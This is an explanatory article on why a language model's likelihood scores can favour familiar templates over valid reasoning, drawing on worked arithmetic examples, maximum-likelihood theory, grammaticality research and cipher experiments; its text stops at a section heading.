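# Template memorisation in generative models: why high likelihood can reflect familiar wording rather than valid reasoning

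## What do likelihood, template and validity mean?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Chatbots write by repeatedly choosing the next piece according to those probabilities. Training fits the probabilities to an enormous body of existing writing, so text that resembles that writing tends to get a high probability. Much of that writing repeats the same forms. Sums look like "a + b = c", school word problems reuse a few plots, and proofs use stock phrases. Template memorisation is the learning of these recurring forms rather than the particular numbers and names that fill them. It makes a model's probability an unreliable sign of good reasoning, because a line of arithmetic or a step in a proof can get a high probability for having a common form, whether or not it is correct.

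People do read it that way. Researchers use the probability to choose among candidate solutions, and some use it as a reward in further training. This sometimes works well, but working out when it does requires some terms, a few of which can be confusing because they have a second meaning elsewhere.

### Scoring a string

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The likelihood of a string (or its sequence probability) is the probability a model gives to the whole string, usually a response y given a prompt x. By the chain rule of probability, it is the product of the token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it:

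P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate the arithmetic with a very small model that predicts each word from only the one before it. Its probabilities come from queries to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. For "I want English food", the probabilities are 0.25 for starting with "I", 0.33 for "want" after "I", 0.0011 for "English" after "want", 0.5 for "food" after "English", and 0.68 for stopping there. Their product is 0.000031, which is so small mostly because "English" rarely follows "want"; "Chinese" is about six times as likely there in the same data. Jurafsky and Martin point out that some of these probabilities reflect grammar and others reflect what people tend to ask for. The likelihood combines both influences in a single number.

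Now take a sum. Suppose the prompt is "7 + 5" and the response has three tokens: an equals sign, a number and a full stop. With made-up but reasonable probabilities, a right and a wrong response come out like this:

| Response | P("=") | P(number) | P(".") | Likelihood | Log-probability | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| = 12 . | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | −1.02 | −0.34 | 1.41 |
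| = 13 . | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.009 | −4.71 | −1.57 | 4.81 |

The log-probability is the logarithm of the likelihood. Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead. The result is zero or below, and a value closer to zero means the string is more likely. Scoring a finished string takes little compute. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes joining the prompt and the response, running the model once, and reading off its prediction at every position.

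Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so it falls as the average log-probability rises. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as the geometric mean of the number of real choices at each token. An average log-probability of −2, in natural logarithms, gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) interprets as a uniform choice among roughly seven tokens per step.

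Each extra token multiplies a string's likelihood by at most one, so long strings score badly whatever their quality. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of *War and Peace*, which will get a far smaller likelihood than *The Little Prince*. On a multiple-choice question with options of different lengths, the raw score may favour the shortest. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. One method in *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare questions, does the equivalent by picking the option whose token probabilities have the highest geometric mean. As *MARS* (2024) notes, the normalised scores no longer form a real probability distribution over strings, though many methods treat them as if they did.

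Normalising by length also lets padding raise a response's score. Suppose a response to "7 + 5" has twenty tokens, of which nineteen are stock phrasing at 0.95 each and one is the wrong number, 13, at 0.02. Its likelihood is about 0.0075, far below the 0.36 of "= 12 .", but its geometric mean per token is 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the short correct response. The length-normalised score therefore ranks the wrong answer first, because the nineteen familiar tokens offset the low probability of the wrong number. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) uses the lowest log-probability of any token in a reasoning step, which would catch this case. However, an unusual but harmless word can lower this minimum as much as a wrong number does.

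### Templates and what fills them

A template is a recurring form with slots, and the filler is what goes into them. In "7 + 5 = 12", the template is "a + b = c" and the fillers are the three numbers. Experimenters also build test sentences this way. *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (2019) used seven templates with seven slots each, filled from lists that included 223 verbs and 164 nouns. Familiarity here means how closely a string's form matches patterns that are frequent in the training data. In the table above, for example, the equals sign and the full stop belong to the template and contribute exactly as much to the wrong response as to the right one.

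Learning a template is different from storing a text word for word, although the two can look identical from outside. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, pulled them apart using Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Their test for memorisation was mechanical. They counted a training passage as memorised if the model, shown its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They then sorted the memorised passages by the likely reason:

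- Recitation covers passages with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses.
- Reconstruction covers passages that follow a predictable pattern, either repeating or counting upwards, like "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
- Recollection is whatever remains, meaning rare passages with no such pattern.

Reconstruction is the relevant category here because a model that has learned the counting rule can reproduce a counting sequence perfectly even if the sequence never appeared in training. An exact match is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the text. Between the smallest model (70 million parameters) and the largest (12 billion), recollection grew from 4.49% to 11.34% of memorised passages, while reconstruction barely changed, apparently because even the smallest models had already learned the simple patterns.

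That taxonomy probably undercounts templates, because its detector looks for only two hand-written patterns, and Prashanth and colleagues found that much of the "recollected" code was templated in ways the detector missed. More importantly, their templates differ from arithmetic because each has a single logical continuation, so anyone who knows the pattern can complete it. The form "a + b = c" specifies only that some number follows the equals sign, so a model can learn the form perfectly and still give the wrong number.

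Researchers need a way to find templates in ordinary prose without writing each one by hand. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) label every word with its part of speech (noun, adjective, preposition and so on) and search for recurring sequences of four to eight labels. One such sequence matches both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which have almost no words in common. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) also treats part-of-speech sequences as templates, and uses sets of sentences with the same sequence to study form separately from meaning.

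These sequences are common in model text. In summaries of film reviews, an average of 95% of model outputs contained at least one six-label template, compared with 38% of human-written texts. The gap is much smaller for systematic reviews of medical evidence (88.3% compared with 83.3%), because people also write those to a formula.

The headline finding from Shaib and colleagues is that 76% of templates in model-generated text occur in the pretraining data, compared with 35% for human-authored text. The detailed experiment is a bit narrower. It covers one model, OLMo-7B Instruct, and finds that 75% of templates occur in the training data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen non-template sequences. A sequence counts as occurring if it is among the 50,000 most common six-label sequences in a ten-billion-token sample. Some gap was to be expected, because templates are by definition frequent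 sequences, and constructions frequent in one body of English tend to be frequent in another. Still, the difference in rank is large, with the median template about 338th in the training data and the median non-template 9,651st.

In the same experiments, the model found text matching a template more likely than other text by the first saved checkpoint, after four billion tokens of training. Average perplexity was around 200 for text matching a template and around 500 for other six-word sequences. Another test from Shaib and colleagues shows that a model can reproduce a template with different words in it. They prompted OLMo-7B with the openings of passages that recur in its training data. It continued 5.3% of them word for word, but 6.4% with the same sequence of parts of speech. In one case, the training text gave an industrial rent of $5.94 per square foot, and the model produced the same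 sentence with $13.92.

Part-of-speech labels are too coarse to show whether a sum is right, because "7 + 5 = 12" and "7 + 5 = 13" would get the same labels.

### Validity, correctness and plausibility

Validity means that each step follows from what comes before it by the rules of the domain. Correctness means that the final answer is right. Plausibility means that a statement, taken alone, fits what people know about the world. The three usually occur together, so it is easy to measure one and believe you have measured another.

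A valid argument guarantees only that if its premises are true, its conclusion is true as well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains. A valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) give an example in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*: all mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk. An invalid argument can also have true premises and a true conclusion: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion doesn't follow, since the same form would "prove" that mice are insects because both need oxygen.

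In mathematics too, an answer can be correct even when the reasoning is invalid. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but cancelling digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes similar cases in models' solutions. One solution sets up a completely wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line states x = 73, the correct answer. In another, the problem asked for m + n, and the solution was right by coincidence because its wrong pair, 9 and 20, has the same sum as the right pair, 7 and 22. Valid reasoning can also produce a wrong answer, as when a student miscopies 7 + 5 as 7 + 6 and then correctly adds to get 13.

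How often a correct answer comes with a bad reasoning step depends heavily on what counts as bad. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark, checks each step of a model's reasoning trace (the intermediate text it writes before it answers) against a supplied context. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct final answer. In some of these, the model had relied on remembered facts instead of the context; in others, it had made a mistake and then fixed it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that had a correct answer and an error somewhere. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it; in seven, it concerned a side claim; and in seven, it was a slip that did not affect the conclusion. Only two had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. An error in the trace therefore often leaves the main argument intact,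 but a grader who looks only at the answer cannot tell which traces those are. Most experiments grade only the answer because that takes less work, so their results measure correctness.

Models can confuse validity with plausibility, at least when they answer without reasoning first. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested how well models classify syllogisms as valid or invalid. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of valid arguments with a false one. The paper measures this bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that plausibility has no effect on the verdict, 1 means that it fully determines it, and negative values indicate a bias in the opposite direction. The model scored 0.348 without written reasoning and 0.096 with it, while Qwen3-14B's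 score fell from 0.213 to 0.014. Poddar and colleagues found a bias in the same direction in 12 of 14 models, though it was under two percentage points in the strongest ones. These results concern written verdicts rather than likelihood scores, so they show a related confusion but don't establish how much it affects likelihood.

Here, syntactic familiarity means only that a surface form is common. Logicians often use "syntactic" for formal validity, as do Poddar and colleagues, whose "syntactic validity" means that the conclusion follows from the premises. The two senses are easy to confuse because a logical scheme looks like a template. The scheme "No F is G; some H is G; therefore some H is not F" has three slots, and every way of filling them yields a valid argument. Filling in a template gives no such guarantee, since "a + b = c" has infinitely many false instances.

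### Likelihood as a verifier

A verifier is any procedure that scores or accepts a candidate solution, such as a person with an answer key, a program that checks proofs, or a second model. In the notation of *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), the likelihood P(y | x) is the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, and a verifier's score V(y | x) is an estimate of the probability that y, once written, is correct. Both can be products of one factor per step, but the likelihoods of all possible responses must sum to one. Ten correct solutions in different words therefore have to share that total, while a good verifier can give all ten a score near 1.

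People use P in place of V mostly because P is easy to obtain. A model computes its token probabilities as it writes, and scoring someone else's text takes one pass. Nobody has to label solutions as right or wrong, as they would to train a verifier, or supply a reference answer. There is also a reasonable intuition, stated in *From Tokens to Steps*, that reliable output should get a relatively high log-probability, while unreliable tokens often get a low one. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) scores a chain of reasoning by its length-normalised log-likelihood given the question and the model's own answer. This also takes one pass and needs no reference answer at test time, but the scoring model has been specially trained to make the score track correctness.

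An untrained likelihood score can be affected by things other than validity. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that most scoring models gave higher average log-likelihood to short, conventionally structured solutions from Llama 3 than to DeepSeek's long chains of reasoning, which included false starts and backtracking. The paper's explanation is that the shorter solutions are more predictable as text.

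## Why does maximum-likelihood training favour familiar patterns?

Models give conventional text a higher likelihood because training minimises their error in predicting the training text, whether or not that text is correct.

### What training minimises

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a model so that its training documents become as probable as possible. In practice, programs minimise the average negative log-probability, or cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

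L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], averaged over documents x drawn from p

where p is the distribution that the training text comes from and p̂ is the model's. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, predicting the next token and fitting whole documents are the same objective, as Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the average splits the loss in two:

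L(p̂) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p̂)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the data, so training can reduce only the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, so the best possible model copies p exactly, including the mistakes in the data.

Suppose "7 + 5 =" appears 100 times in the training text, followed by 12 in 98 cases and by 13 in the other two. The loss on those lines is −98 log p̂(12) − 2 log p̂(13), which is lowest when the model gives 12 a probability of 0.98 and 13 a probability of 0.02. If the counts were reversed, the probabilities would be too. Training favours the correct answer here only because people usually write sums correctly.

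Real models don't fit every context separately, though. A model that sees thousands of sums can lower its loss by learning to add, and it will then correctly answer sums it has never seen. Training might therefore favour the truth even when the data do not. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct derivation and once with an incorrect one. The score was the probability the model gave to the correct version, divided by the total it gave to that version and all the possible wrong ones. A model that only copied the training frequencies would score 50%.

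The result depended on the kind of mistake. When the mistakes were random, the correct version's share was 59.0% in the main experiment's largest model (86 million parameters). When all the mistakes of a type came from one false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% after matching for length, so the model did not meaningfully favour the correct version. Making the false rule more common was enough for models to favour it. When 60% of the training text followed the false rule, models scored the false version higher in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they scored it higher in 90%.

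One plausible explanation is that a model can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a correct rule, but can't predict a random mistake from the problem. In a further experiment with models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, Krestnikov varied whether the model could learn which wrong answer went with which problem. The correct share was between 54% and 57% when the wrong answers were unpredictable, and between 43% and 45% when they were learnable. That drop could also mean that the models were less sure of the correct answer, which still beat the particular wrong answer used in training. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, lost to the correct rule for reasons Krestnikov could not identify. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, but the experiments give little reason to expect the maximum-likelihood objective to filter out systematic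 errors, and many human errors, such as forgetting to carry, are systematic.

### Splitting the score into template, operands and result

The likelihood of a line of arithmetic combines the probability of its form, of the numbers put into that form, and of the result given those numbers. By the chain rule,

log P(line) = log P(template) + log P(operands | template) + log P(result | template, operands)

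Only the result term is related to whether the line is correct. A hypothetical model with two templates shows how much the other terms can matter.

Template A is ordinary single-digit addition, and the model assigns it probability 0.999. Each of the 100 digit pairs has probability 0.01. Given a pair, the correct sum has probability 0.9, and the other 18 numbers from 0 to 18 share the remaining 0.1 equally.

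Template B is addition modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 7, so 5 + 4 = 2. The template has a probability of 0.001. Within it, each of the 49 operand pairs has a probability of 1/49, and the correct result again has a probability of 0.9. The model is therefore equally accurate on both kinds of sum.

| Line | Template | Operands | Result | Total log-probability | Likelihood |
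|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 = 9 (right) | −0.001 | −4.605 | −0.105 | −4.711 | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 + 4 = 8 (wrong) | −0.001 | −4.605 | −5.193 | −9.799 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Modulo 7: 5 + 4 = 2 (right) | −6.908 | −3.892 | −0.105 | −10.905 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The wrong sum is about three times as likely as the correct modular line because its template and operands are much more common. A wrong result makes a line in template A 162 times less likely than the correct result would (0.9 divided by 0.1/18). But the modular line's template and operands are together about 490 times rarer than the sum's, and 490/162 is about 3.

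This can't happen when both sums use template A with the same operands. "5 + 4 = 9" and "5 + 4 = 8" have the same template and operand terms, so the right sum is favoured by 162 to 1. The same is true if the prompt already contains "5 + 4 =" and the response is only a number. This no longer holds when the response is a whole solution, because two solutions may use different methods, and each line the model writes adds its own template and operand terms to the score.

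The threefold advantage depends on the model still making a fair number of mistakes. If the wrong sums shared a probability of less than about 0.033 instead of 0.1, the right modular line would be more likely than any of them, so a better model of arithmetic would fix this particular case. But a valid form can be arbitrarily rare. If template B were a thousand times rarer, the wrong sums would have to share less than about 0.000033 for the right modular line to be more likely. A model can therefore become very accurate on common material and still assign a higher likelihood to an error in a common form than to a correct line in a rare one.

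The objective also rewards improvement on the rare template much less. Suppose every sum in the training text is correct, and compare a model that guesses results uniformly with one that gives the right result a probability of 0.9. Learning template A's results lowers the average loss by 2.84 per line. Learning template B's lowers it by only 0.0018, because the gain counts on one line in a thousand. This difference of about 1,500 times is a reason to expect models to learn common forms early, as OLMo did in the experiments by Shaib and colleagues.

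For simplicity, the example gives every correct sum in a template the same probability. In real models, the result term can depend on how common the answer is.

Separating these terms in ordinary solutions is harder because nobody has marked which words belong to the template. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) shuffles the training data so that questions are paired with other questions' answers. Reasoning tokens then become hard to predict, while boilerplate tokens stay as predictable as before because a phrase like "the answer is" fits any question. However, the method sorts tokens by whether they depend on the question, not by whether they are correct, and a wrong number can depend on the question as much as a right one.

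### One wrong answer or all of them?

The 162-to-1 margin overstates how reliably the model writes the right sum, because it compares that sum with only one of the 18 wrong ones. The wrong sums share a total probability of 0.1, so the odds that the model writes the right sum are 9 to 1.

Krestnikov shows how comparing the right answer with one wrong answer at a time can mislead. If a model gives half its probability to the right answer and splits the other half equally among two or more wrong ones, the right answer beats each wrong one, even though right and wrong answers get equal probability overall. Krestnikov trained 3.5-million-parameter models on text in which the mistakes came from between one and ten false rules. The proportion of pairs in which the correct version scored higher rose from 47% with one rule to 90% with ten. Meanwhile, the correct version's share of the total probability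 fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Part of that fall comes from the measure, which includes more stray probability as the number of wrong strings grows, but there was no sign of an improvement.

The one-to-one margin is the relevant number for choosing among a few written candidates, while the total is relevant for estimating how often the model will be right.

### How linguists handle the same problem

Linguists have argued for decades about what a sentence's probability reveals about its grammar. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but almost nobody would have expected to hear it when he coined it. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) formalises the problem mathematically in a way that closely resembles the arithmetic example.

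They suppose that a writer starts with a message m and then either expresses it grammatically (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s adds up all the ways of producing it:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over messages m and over g = 0 and 1

For simplicity, each message has exactly one grammatical form. Errors happen with a small probability ε, and each error is one of K equally likely kinds. If no much commoner message lies within a slip or two of the string, two approximations follow:

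P(grammatical string) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(its message)

P(string with one error) ≈ (ε/K) × P(its likeliest message)

A single error therefore lowers a string's probability by a factor of (1 − ε)K/ε. With ε = 0.1 and K = 18, this factor is 162, the same as in template A. If two strings have the same message, P(m) cancels and the grammatical one is more probable. If their messages differ, a grammatical string with an unusual message can be less probable than an ungrammatical string with a common one.

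Hu and colleagues give an example with eight strings, made by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". The first is ungrammatical, but people write about one moon more often than about several because Earth has only one.

A minimal pair is two strings that differ only in the property being tested, here a grammatical sentence and a version of it with one error and the same likely message. The framework predicts that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well within such pairs but poorly when the sentences are unpaired. Hu and colleagues tested their predictions on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about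 80% of the time. The separation was much weaker when the researchers pooled all the English sentences and ignored the pairing. They measured it by the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This chance was no higher than 0.75 for any of the five scores they tried, including one that divided by length.

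The log-probabilities of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were strongly correlated. If a sentence was likely, its ungrammatical version tended to be likely too. This shows that the score depends strongly on the message, not on grammar alone. The correlation weakened when the two sentences differed more in meaning, as the framework predicts.

Evelina Leivada and others have argued that minimal pairs are not a fair test. People can judge a sentence without seeing a corrected version beside it, so a model that knows grammar should have some probability threshold that separates good sentences from bad. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) tests a related prediction, that if probability reflects grammar, it should drop more for ungrammatical sentences than for sentences with other kinds of violation. It did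 not reliably do so. Hu and colleagues' framework can explain this result, because an odd meaning lowers P(m), which sometimes reduces a sentence's probability more than a grammatical error does. The two sides largely agree about the measurements, but disagree about whether poor separation shows a lack of grammatical knowledge or only that probability is a poor measure of it.

There is some evidence that a language model can hold information about whether a sentence is well formed, which its likelihood mixes with other things. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on a model's internal activations to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The classifier beat length-normalised log-probability on established grammar tests, which it had not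 been trained on, but log-probability did better on tests of whether a sentence's meaning was plausible. The two scores were weakly to moderately correlated, from 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and the test.

### Does the argument extend to logical validity?

Extending this account from grammar to logical validity is an inference, because Hu and colleagues tested sentences rather than sums or proofs, and Wang and colleagues left formal languages to future work. The algebra is easy to adapt by replacing the message with a template and operands, and the grammatical error with a wrong result, but its assumptions are less certain to hold.

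The framework needs errors to be rare for any given message. This is reasonable for grammar, since fluent writers usually make their verbs agree. On a hard mathematical problem, most written attempts might be wrong, and many might be wrong in the same way. Then ε is large and K is small, and the wrong version can have a higher likelihood than the correct one, even within a minimal pair.

Minimal pairs are also harder to construct for arguments than for sums. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) includes a benchmark of 2,048 pairs of correct and incorrect additions and as many of multiplications, to be scored by probability in the same way as grammatical pairs. For an argument, the premises "All labradors are canines" and "All labradors are dogs" imply that some dogs are canines, but not that all dogs are canines, although this is true and probably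 more natural to write. Changing "some" to "all" makes the argument invalid, but it also changes the message, so P(m) no longer cancels.

The closest evidence on logic comes from models' verdicts on whether arguments are valid. Besides finding a bias towards plausible conclusions, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to "valid" and "plausible". Their average cosine similarity was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The similarity between "valid" and two control concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the "plausible" direction to the activations could change a verdict from invalid to valid. This makes it more believable that plausibility also affects likelihood scores for arguments, but the experiment did not measure those scores.

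### Likelihood as a test of validity

Kalai and colleagues connect likelihood to validity more directly by asking how well a model's probabilities would work as a classifier. They divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings V and errors E. The training text contains only valid strings. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in E.

They then define an Is-It-Valid test. Half of its items are valid strings drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. The classifier accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the proportion of the test that this classifier gets wrong, then

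err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof considers the two ways the classifier can fail. When it wrongly accepts a string, that string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. The string therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

If the classifier rejects valid strings, the argument relies on calibration. Suppose the rejected valid strings make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model gives about 30% of its own probability to strings below the threshold. Little of that can go to valid strings, because at most |V| of them fall below the threshold and each of those has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

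The δ term, which allows for imperfect calibration, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Cross-entropy training tends to make δ small because, if it were large, multiplying the probabilities of those strings by some constant and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will have made it by the end of training.

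The clearest case is a model that has to state a person's birthday in a fixed format, has never seen the date, and can't decline to answer. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. The best the model can do is give every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies all the valid strings and none of the errors, which makes err_iiv one half. With δ at zero, the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

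For a whole population, the bound depends on the proportion of people's birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text, because the proportion of items seen once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. This result goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models trained on facts about films. As the proportion of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%, the proportion of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the proportion seen once partly because the models became less calibrated, which loosens the bound. Deliberately repeating as few as 5% of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40%. The repetition made the models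 less calibrated, so in that setting a worse fit to the data's distribution produced more truthful text.

### What the bound does not show

A person's birthday is arbitrary, so a model cannot infer it from their name, but a model can learn to add from examples and apply the rule to new numbers. Kalai and Vempala write that there is "no statistical reason" for models to make errors on systematic facts such as 572 < 120523. If a model classifies sums well, err_iiv is small, so the minimum error rate set by the bound is small or zero.

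A model can still fail on systematic material if it is too limited to represent the rule. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". In both cases it predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it must get at least half of these completions wrong, even if it has learned the template perfectly. Modern models can use far more context.

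The bound also applies only to models whose probabilities still match the data. A program that uses a calculator and a database of answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors. It would be badly calibrated, with a large δ, so the bound would not rule it out. Post-training can make a model more like this program.

The test's biggest limitation for judging reasoning is how it samples errors. Kalai and colleagues consider only plausible strings but draw errors uniformly from that set, so a tempting mistake in textbook style counts no more than any other. Someone choosing among a model's own solutions sees a different mix of errors, because the model writes its most likely mistakes most often.

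In the invented arithmetic model, the two templates allow 149 right lines and 2,094 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/2,094, or about 0.00048. Every right single-digit sum has a likelihood above the threshold, and every wrong line has one below it. All 49 right modular lines are also below the threshold, so the classifier wrongly rejects them, but they make up only one valid item in a thousand. If the training text has the same mixture of templates and no mistakes, the classifier gets 99.95% of the Is-It-Valid test right, even though each of those 49 right lines has a lower likelihood than any of the 1,800 wrong single-digit sums.

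## What happens when the correct answer is an unlikely string?

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". To decode a message, you count back the same number of places, which works equally well for a news story and for nonsense, so how likely the answer is as English should make no difference. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested language models on this and similar tasks in *Embers of Autoregression* and found that likelihood often does make a difference.

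### A prior over answers

They predicted the effect from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is the prior, or how likely the output is before seeing the input. P(input | output) measures how well the output accounts for the input. Only one plain text can produce a given coded message with a given shift, so P(input | output) should be zero for every wrong answer, which would make the prior irrelevant. But if a model's decoding is slightly uncertain, it gives some weight to several candidates, and the prior affects which one it outputs. McCoy and colleagues assume only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it did this calculation.

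One of their test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", coded with a shift of 13. The last word becomes "bjy", whereas "own" would have become "bja". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds "own" 10,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of this sentence. Suppose also that it decodes the last letter correctly 99% of the time, and that the 25 possible mistakes are equally common. The coded letter is then about 2,500 times as probable if the word is "owl" as if it is "own" (0.99 compared with 0.0004), so "own" is still about 4 times as likely overall. With 99.9% reliable decoding, the factor would be about 25,000, and "owl" would be more likely. Better decoding should therefore shrink the effect, although a strange enough answer could bring it back. The same was true of the invented arithmetic model, where greater accuracy could make up for a rare template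 only up to a point.

GPT-4 did in fact write "own".

### GPT-4 on likely and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. They made a less likely version of each by replacing some words with unexpected ones of the same length, and an even less likely version by shuffling the words of the second. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's accuracy fell as the correct answers became less likely:

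| Task | Likely answers | Unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Turning Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Joining the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The gap in the last task may be so small because the answers were single words, and even the unlikely ones, such as "Gamelin", were real words. In the article-swapping task, the input and output are nearly identical, so the effects of their likelihoods are hard to separate, although further experiments suggested that the output's likelihood mattered more. Input likelihood also had some effect elsewhere. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences with a shift of 13, its accuracy was 21% for likely inputs and 11% for unlikely ones.

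The "owl" sentence came from an experiment on the kinds of mistakes models make. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each news sentence to a similar-looking word that didn't fit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both wrote the original, more natural sentence more often than the correct one. For instance, "collaborate with otters" became "collaborate with others". The models ran at temperature zero, which selects the most probable token at each step. So when GPT-4 wrote "others", it must have given that continuation a higher probability than the correct one, even though the prompt contained the coded message and the instructions.

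When GPT-4 could barely decode a cipher, its answers sometimes had nothing to do with the message. It decoded a sentence about a doctor who founded a university, written with a shift of ten, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This fits the Bayesian account, since the prior should dominate when the model gets little information from the input. Other errors fit less well. With a shift of two, GPT-4 turned "decision" into "decryption", a much less common word but one related to the instructions about ciphers.

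### Common and rare versions of a task

Accuracy also depended on how often people perform the task, which is different from how likely the answer is. GPT-4 decoded 82% of news sentences encoded with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A shift of one is the usual textbook example and Julius Caesar used a shift of three, so both appear online far more often than a shift of two.

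Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 got 33% of answers right with the formula (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and none with (7/5)x + 31, which has no particular use. When McCoy and colleagues chose the inputs so that both formulas had the same correct answers, the scores were 44% and 0%. The likelihood of the answers can't explain that difference, so GPT-4 had probably learned the familiar formula better.

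GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which people mention about 150 times less often in web text. Sorting numbers serves as a control because people mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards is not harder in general.

### Does reasoning first remove the effect?

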